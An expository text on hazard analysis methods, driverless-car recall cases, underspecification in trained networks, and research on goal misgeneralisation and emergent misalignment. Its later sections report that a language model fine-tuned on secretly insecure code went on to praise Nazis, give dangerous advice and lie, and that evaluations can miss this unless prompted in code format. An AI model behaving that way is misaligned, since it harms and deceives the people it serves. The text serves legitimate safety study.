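HAZOP and STPA both begin with the system, but *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, begins with the place where the system will work. Developers who follow it build a model of the *operational domain* that includes everything there that could affect safety, including things unrelated to the system's task.

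A hazard analysis can overlook dangerous conditions if its categories are too broad. A model of an office that contains "doors" may leave out that some sensors cannot detect a translucent one, and a model of a pedestrian area that contains "people" may leave out the difference between adults and children. But if developers divide every category finely, they get more combinations than they can analyse. For the taxi, "wet road" is probably too broad, since it includes both drizzle and half a metre of water.

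Developers then break each operating scenario into steps and mark the points where the system selects an action. At each point they combine the real state of the surroundings, the state in the system's internal model, and the available actions. If deep water lies ahead and the taxi's model contains it, stopping avoids the water but may obstruct traffic. If the model does not contain the water, the taxi will probably drive into it. If the model contains water that is not there, a sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision.

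Developers turn these combinations into hazardous scenarios, written in a standard form that joins a situation, a state of the surroundings and an action. For the taxi, one scenario is "the taxi is following its route, deep water covers the lane ahead, and the taxi continues at its current speed." Hawkins and colleagues leave the internal model out of this statement because a perception error is only one possible cause. The resulting requirement therefore applies both to a taxi that missed the water and to one that detected it and drove on.

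Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can list every scenario for an urban street. Yet their template for the safety argument includes the claim that all hazardous scenarios have been identified. The evidence for that claim comes from the analysis and from checks such as an independent review or further simulation. Any of these could reveal an omission, but the list may still be incomplete if none does. The guidance partly allows for this by requiring developers to plan for operation outside the domain and to design systems that can adapt to events nobody anticipated.

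### Comparisons between methods

Researchers have compared how many hazards the various methods find, but mostly on a small scale.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students, in three groups of seven, analyse a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students used STPA and two older methods. *Fault tree analysis* works backwards from a known hazard to the events that could cause it, and *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works forwards from the possible failures of each component. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by the number of different software safety requirements the students identified. The students identified the most with STPA, but it took longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to use.

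The number of requirements is a rough measure because a trivial requirement counts as much as a vital one. The students were also beginners, so the result may not apply to experienced teams.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. Leveson and colleagues analysed an aircraft wheel brake with STPA and compared the results with those of the aviation industry's recommended process. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. The finding is useful, though it comes from the inventor of STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, in this case over functional hazard analysis. But in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a forward collision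 avoidance system and got similar results.

STPA probably has an advantage when the danger lies in interactions between parts that are working, because FMEA starts with parts that fail. None of these studies had a complete list of the real hazards to check the results against, so a method that found twice as many hazards as another might still have found only a small fraction of them. The studies also compared structured methods only with each other, not with a group of engineers working without one.

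### Language models as analysts

Analysts have limited time and imagination, so researchers have begun using language models to suggest hazards and edge cases (rare situations near the limits of what a system can handle).

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model generated room layouts, and a second critiqued them. The simulator then ran each layout 50 times. If the robot did badly, the program prompted for similar layouts, and otherwise for new ones. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, for a total of 25,600 runs per set.

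In the random layouts, the robot succeeded in about 80% of runs. It succeeded less often and collided more in the language models' layouts. In one of the worst layouts, with obstacles clustered near the start, it collided 89 times over 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of them. The search also exposed weaknesses that an engineer could act on, including the lack of a rear-facing sensor to use when reversing and the robot's inability to detect when it was boxed in.

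The comparison somewhat favors the language models because their layouts usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random methods varied both numbers. Some of the extra failures may therefore come from crowded rooms and longer tasks rather than clever layouts. The models also covered less of the space and tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods and note that random search found one very bad layout by chance.

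The format is a more basic restriction, because each layout consists only of obstacles and tiles with their sizes, values and positions. The language model cannot put a puddle in the room, because the format has no entry for one. Hodge and colleagues say that the format could include weather or moving objects, but a person would first have to think of adding them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on *SAFARI*, a benchmark of 3,000 cases from hazard analyses in industrial car projects. All the cases involve a car that produces drive force when it should not. Each model received a description of the situation and had to state the hazard, the people at risk and the risk category. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score was only 0.200 out of 1 for explaining how the hazardous event would arise and 0.261 for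 the risk category. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the rate of one dangerous error, assigning the lowest category to cases that needed a higher one, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

These scores measure agreement with the engineers who did the original analyses, so a model that described a real hazard they had missed would probably score lower. Stronger models have also come out since. The more relevant limitation is that the benchmark supplies the weather, the road layout and the speeds, so it tests whether a model can reason about conditions somebody has already listed, not whether it can think of new ones. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that leaving out critical details of the situation was a major source of error, which would be a serious weakness in a search for missing conditions.

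Language models can also carry out STPA, as the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does. An analysis of the tool itself listed as hazards that its output might vary between runs without the user knowing and that it might cite a nonexistent safety standard. A team could make use of the variation by combining results from several runs. But if a second run adds hazards, the first list was incomplete, and the second may be too.

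### No test for completeness

None of these methods includes a test of whether the analysis is complete. A team can fill every cell of a HAZOP table, but the table contains only the properties the team chose. In STPA, a team can check every command in the control structure and still miss a circumstance in which one of them is dangerous. SACE also depends on what developers include in the domain model. Molloy and McDermid call hazard identification a creative process, with guidewords as prompts. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that their program has no absolute measure of coverage, since its purpose is to find scenarios that nobody knows about.

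A second team or a different language model is worth using because it may find a condition the first one missed. If it finds nothing new, the first team can be somewhat more confident in its analysis, but people with similar training may miss the same conditions, and so may models trained on similar text.

Practitioners can fairly reply that a method is worth using, even if it doesn't find every hazard, as long as it finds some that the team would otherwise have missed and the team can apply it with the resources it has. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers of advanced AI assign one or two people to try STPA on a single threat and compare the hazards they find with those from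 existing techniques.

The reply is convincing, although the direct evidence for it is little more than the wheel-brake study and the robot experiment. Prokop's review of aerospace incidents also suggests that there are many missing conditions to find, since someone could reasonably have anticipated most of the situations that the missing code should have handled. A prompt as simple as "the command stops too soon" might have been enough to identify some of them.

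ISO 21448 relies on monitoring after release to find the conditions that no prompt brings to mind. Nolte and colleagues add that a company should reassess the risk when evidence from the road contradicts an assumption made during development, and in severe cases ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem.

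## Driverless cars in conditions their requirements did not cover

Driverless taxis have been on public roads long enough to encounter many conditions that nobody planned for. When a company in the United States finds a safety defect in its cars, it has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means updating the software in cars the company already owns. In these reports, companies describe the design but not every requirement behind it, so readers sometimes have to guess which requirement was missing.

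Five cases from these reports and official investigations went wrong in different but overlapping ways. Several also involved an ordinary fault in perception or programming, so they are weaker evidence that a car can meet its requirements and still be hazardous.

| What went wrong | Main case | Ordinary fault involved? |
|---|---|---|
| The design did not represent the condition | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, unstable classification |
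| The car detected the condition but responded wrongly | Waymo, San Antonio, 2026 | Unknown |
| A response that is normally safe did harm in the circumstances | Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Yes, a misread collision |
| Many cars each did something sensible and overloaded a shared resource | Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | None reported in the cars |
| A repair dealt with one cause, but the behaviour continued | Waymo, Austin, 2025–26 | Yes, a software update |

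### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

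Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from their observed speed, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

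The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classed her as a pedestrian. It switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then settled for a time on "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

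At that point Uber's rules for emergencies applied. The system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was concerned that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at about 39 mph. The system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

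Within Uber's braking limits, a car at that speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in just over two seconds without braking. A correct prediction three seconds before impact would therefore have left enough time to stop.

The NTSB states that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, but people at Uber knew about them. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber's fleet had driven that test route about 50,000 times. A hazard analysis could easily have identified this condition, since the company's training course already covered it.

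Uber later changed the software so that a pedestrian's possible goals included crossing mid-block, and so that reclassifying an object no longer erased its history. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of an impact. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The company also stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

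The Tempe crash is a clear case of a missing requirement, but it also involved other failures. The unstable classification was an ordinary perception fault, and steadier software might have predicted the pedestrian's path even without the extra goal. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

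### Floodwater that the car detected

Alphabet's Waymo runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. Its recall over flooded roads, mentioned earlier, followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when one of its cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, Texas, swept away the car, which was unoccupied.

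Waymo has not said what caused the defect. Engineers may have chosen slowing down over stopping to reduce the risk of a rear-end collision, or the behaviour might equally have come from a programming error. The sensors detected the water, so this is a better example than Tempe of a hazard that improved detection alone would not remove.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and altered maps to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy narrowed the operational design domain and kept cars away from the danger in practice, but it did not change how they responded to water. It also introduced a new environment assumption, that Waymo could tell in advance which roads would flood.

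Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall report on 6 May. That month it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. During the San Francisco storm in November, its taxis instead got stuck at flooded streets and held up traffic.

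### Pulling over after a collision

A car that stops in a traffic lane after a crash may cause another one. Cruise, the driverless car company owned by General Motors, therefore designed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision, but to stay where they were after others. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Either response is a fallback, the simpler behaviour that a system switches to when it cannot continue safely.

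On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian. Cruise explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the software wrongly classed this as a side collision. After initially stopping, the taxi tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian with it, for 20 feet (about 6 metres) according to Autoblog (2023).

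Pulling over after a minor collision with another car reduces risk, but it was the worst available response when an injured person was on the ground in front of the driverless taxi. The manoeuvre harmed that person, yet it would have met a requirement to clear the lane after a collision.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears because the software misclassified the collision. The design already allowed the taxi to stay where it was, and it might have done so if the classification had been correct. But the design also let a single misclassification set a car moving next to someone it had just hit. A rule against moving until the software or a person had located the pedestrian would have worked despite the error, though it would also have left more cars stopped in traffic after minor collisions.

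Cruise took about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations to see when the problem might recur, partly because the circumstances were rare. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company reported that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on 2 October.

### Hundreds of cars and one remote team

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a confirmation request to *remote assistance*, a team of people who advise the cars from a distance, and waits for a reply before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment and had worked well in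 smaller outages.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above usual and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

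During those eleven hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The total also includes stops for congestion and other reasons, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

A team that answers requests from driverless cars can keep up easily on most days but fall behind quickly when requests increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes.

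The rule that a car should request guidance when it could not determine how to proceed was sensible for each car, and a test of one car at one dark traffic signal would have found nothing wrong. But the rule assumed that guidance would arrive promptly, which held as long as cars needed it at different times. That assumption failed when the power cut caused hundreds of cars to need guidance at once.

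The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. The hotline that emergency services use to get stranded Waymo cars moved was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

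The SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also has records of an earlier warning sign in June 2025, when dispatchers handling another emergency had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

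Of the five cases, this one best supports the argument about requirements, because no reported fault in the cars explains it. The event was still foreseeable, since San Francisco has had large emergencies before and call-centre planners know that many simultaneous calls can overwhelm the staff.

Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. A company manager told city leaders that cars with this information do not need to contact remote assistance at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue for assistance, but it also removes a human check when junctions are most disorderly. The thousands of successful crossings in December give some reason to think that the cars can manage. If an earthquake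 left rubble in the streets, however, knowing about the blackout would not tell a car whether it could get past. The SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that account for the size of each company's fleet.

### Repairs that did not end the behaviour

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then set off again too early. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

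Waymo gives the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The early departures began only after a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the feature then made the car drive on.

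The feature and the new prediction method each had a sensible purpose, and the danger came from combining them, as it did when Ariane 4's software flew on Ariane 5. But this was as much a programming fault as a gap in the requirements, because Waymo presumably required its cars to obey the law on school buses, and they didn't. Testing the new release with a stationary bus might have exposed the problem.

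Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated its cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December and reported that the earlier behaviour had led to 12 citations and no collisions. But by 1 December the Austin school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Some of those violations may have had other causes. The district had asked Waymo to suspend operations while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused.

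An incident on 12 January 2026, after the update, had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The update had changed how the software chose between waiting and clearing the way, but it could not prevent a person from giving the wrong answer.

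On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation happened after the update was complete. The behaviour had continued, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the update was much longer, so even a greatly reduced rate could produce more incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes the company as saying that it has received no citations since March 2026. Citations depend on somebody recording and reporting the car, but eight months without one is still encouraging.

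In spring 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into sections of freeway that were closed for construction. Seven did so on a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons, which may have acted together. The software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and it sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and all its driverless cars had the software repair by the end of the month.

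On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone. The next day, one of its cars tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Nobody has yet published the cause of the new incursions, so it is unclear whether the June repair failed or the cars met a situation the repair was never meant to handle.

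### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo often answers criticism by pointing to its crash record. In the most recent figures, given in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles over the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. In December 2025, it had reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians in the cities where it operates.

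These figures come from Waymo, which benefits from the comparison. NPR, which discloses that Google gives it money, notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but did not compare that rate with human drivers'. The number of accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road.

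The percentages depend on which human drivers and roads Waymo uses for the comparison. But even if the true reduction in serious crashes were 80% rather than 95%, replacing human drivers with these cars would prevent most such crashes.

Human drivers also fail in dangerous ways, some worse than anything in the recall reports. The operator in Tempe was looking down at her phone. Five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January. A driverless car can be safer on average than a tired or distracted driver even if it can't handle every condition.

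Driverless cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still be far more dangerous in a rare condition. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some large distance and driverless cars have five. Suppose too that one mile in 100,000 runs through an unusual condition in which driverless cars are a thousand times as dangerous as people. If people are no more dangerous there than elsewhere, they would have an average of 0.001 crashes in that condition (100 / 100,000), and the driverless cars would have one of their five. The driverless cars would still be 95% safer overall, but a fifth of their serious crashes would happen in one hundred-thousandth of their mileage. Someone who repairs roads for a living might spend much more time in that condition than other people do.

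Crash rates also leave out harm that does not involve a crash, such as the 40-minute delay of the ambulance in San Francisco. They do not count a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child, however close the child was. Cars with the same software can also make the same mistake on the same day, as the seven cars in the construction zones did, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

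The California DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless cars were an imminent hazard on freeways because they kept entering construction zones with workers in them. It considered this danger separately from the cars' overall record and still allowed Waymo to carry passengers on city streets.

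## How training produces behaviour that nobody specified

Waymo's cars drove into construction zones partly because their software sometimes failed to recognise the zones. A driverless car's perception software is normally learned from data, so it has no written rule for construction zones that an engineer could correct.

A neural network's developers collect examples, such as street images with the correct labels, and choose a score for how well the network's outputs match those labels. A program then adjusts the numbers inside the network until the score stops improving. The examples and the score take the place of a specification. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that the network's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how completely and correctly the examples represent the conditions in which it will operate. The adjustment is also partly random, and nobody can reliably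 predict how the network will respond to inputs it has not seen.

If a written specification leaves out floods, a reviewer may notice the omission. A trained network produces an output for every image, including images unlike any it was trained on, so its gaps are much harder to see.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a team trains a component to decide whether the taxi should stop for standing water. It receives two measurements, the depth and the width of the water, and the team supplies four examples with the right answer. Two simple rules fit all of them:

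| Water ahead | Right answer | Rule A: stop if deeper than 15 cm | Rule B: stop if wider than 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm deep, 1 m wide | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| 4 cm deep, 3 m wide | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| 30 cm deep, 12 m wide | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 45 cm deep, 20 m wide | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| **New case:** 40 cm deep, 2 m wide | Stop | Stop | **Drive** |

The new case might be a hole where the road has collapsed over a drain. Under Rule B, the taxi drives into it. Another thousand examples from the same streets would not distinguish between the rules if deep water there is always wide as well. A test on *held-out data*, which developers set aside from the same collection, would not distinguish between them either, because both rules would score perfectly.

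The rule that training produces may depend on factors unrelated to safety. For instance, if the sensors measure width more precisely than depth, Rule B will probably be easier to learn.

Training returns one of the functions whose expected error on data like the training data is close to the lowest achievable. If these functions behave differently on other data, selecting for low error alone does not favour a safe one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem *underspecification*.

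One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 1.2 and D = 1 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But infections peak at about 1.5% of the population in the first epidemic and about 30% in the second.

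### Fifty networks with the same score

To test whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. These copies differed only in the random choices made during the last stage of training.

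They then ran stress tests. Some used ImageNet photographs with added defects, at the most severe setting. Another, ObjectNet, showed familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points:

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
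| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to accuracy on pixelated ones, so a team that used it to choose the best copy would have learned almost nothing about that copy's accuracy on pixelated photographs.

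The poor results were mainly due to pixelation, which lowered the average copy's score by 56 percentage points. A lucky seed would have recovered only a few of those points. The experiment is good evidence that it is arbitrary which of several equally scoring functions training produces, but it does not show that any of the 50 copies was safe to use. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only a few of the functions that training could have produced, so they probably underestimated the variation.

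They got a similar result with ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more in accuracy on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Two copies that gave nearly identical confidence levels with the four familiar types differed noticeably with the fifth. A clinic that bought the new camera would have to test its own copy to find out how it behaved.

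Underspecification is different from a misleading pattern in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did predict the diagnosis, so any copy trained to score well on those images would tend to use them. Comparing copies would not expose the defect, because they would all share it.

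### The agent that ignored the coin

A learned component that chooses actions can carry its skills into a new situation and use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

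Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, and it learned to do so reliably. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Going to the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

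The agent still picked up many coins by accident, because they lay in its path. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that such an agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting and that its sequence of moves, τ, satisfy p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). This inequality means that the moves are more probable if the agent is maximising some reward than if it is following an undirected routine. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour without implying that it has wishes.

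They argue that this may be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one only has accidents. An accident at 54 km/h can still kill someone, so the argument is mainly about the possible extent and duration of the harm. A taxi that cannot cope with a strange street will probably stall or steer erratically, which a remote operator can notice, but one that drives smoothly to the wrong place gives no such warning. The CoinRun agent would likewise have passed any check for collisions or getting stuck.

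### Insecure code and harmful answers

General-purpose language models can change in a similar way, with much wider effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

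How often this behaviour appears depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rates in the original study by Betley's team as 20% of answers to eight questions and 6% of answers to 48 others. The team chose the eight after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in advance, so 6% is the fairer figure.

The original study had two controls. One model learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly harmful in the original tests, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the behaviour. Betley's team suggested that intent made the difference, since a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher but would have no good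 reason to secretly give it to someone who had not asked for it.

The training examples fit at least two rules: a narrow one, "write insecure code when asked to program", and a general one, "do harm in general". Developers would expect the model to learn the narrow rule. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed before publication did not predict the general one. The paper suggests that training arrives at the general rule because it is measurably more stable and more efficient than the narrow rule, which models can also learn.

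### Disagreement about the cause

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They reproduced the effect with new answers to the same 6,000 programming requests, and with bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Rewarding the model for wrong answers, without giving it bad examples to copy, had the same effect.

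They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning and strengthened each in turn to see whether the model's answers became harmful. They called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, the model had already learned a representation of a malicious character in its earlier training, and fine-tuning on insecure code made that representation more active.

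Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. Closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model simply instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. When they kept the content of the examples but changed the format, for instance by turning medical advice into code, the rate of harmful answers fell by about half on average.

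The correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues grouped the questions and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. Still, it is hard to explain if fine-tuning switches the whole model to a single evil character. Both accounts could be partly right. A feature might control harmful answers and also respond more strongly to questions that resemble the training examples. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so nobody has yet compared them properly.

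Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even without malicious examples. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences. It cites a rate of 4.0% from another team that used harmful code. With rates this low, some of the difference between results for harmful and harmless data could come from the choice of questions or from the language models that usually grade the answers.

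### Remedies and what they leave behind

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the effect in a model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a smaller model that had learned to give risky financial advice recovered after only 40. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

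Another option is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it learned to write insecure code and looked for the last copy with no significant increase in harmful answers. In five of the seven runs where harmful answers increased, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. A developer using this method has to test for the right kind of harm, because the test results determine which copy to keep.

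Dubiński and colleagues show how such a test can mislead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 25% when they told it to format its answers as Python code. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

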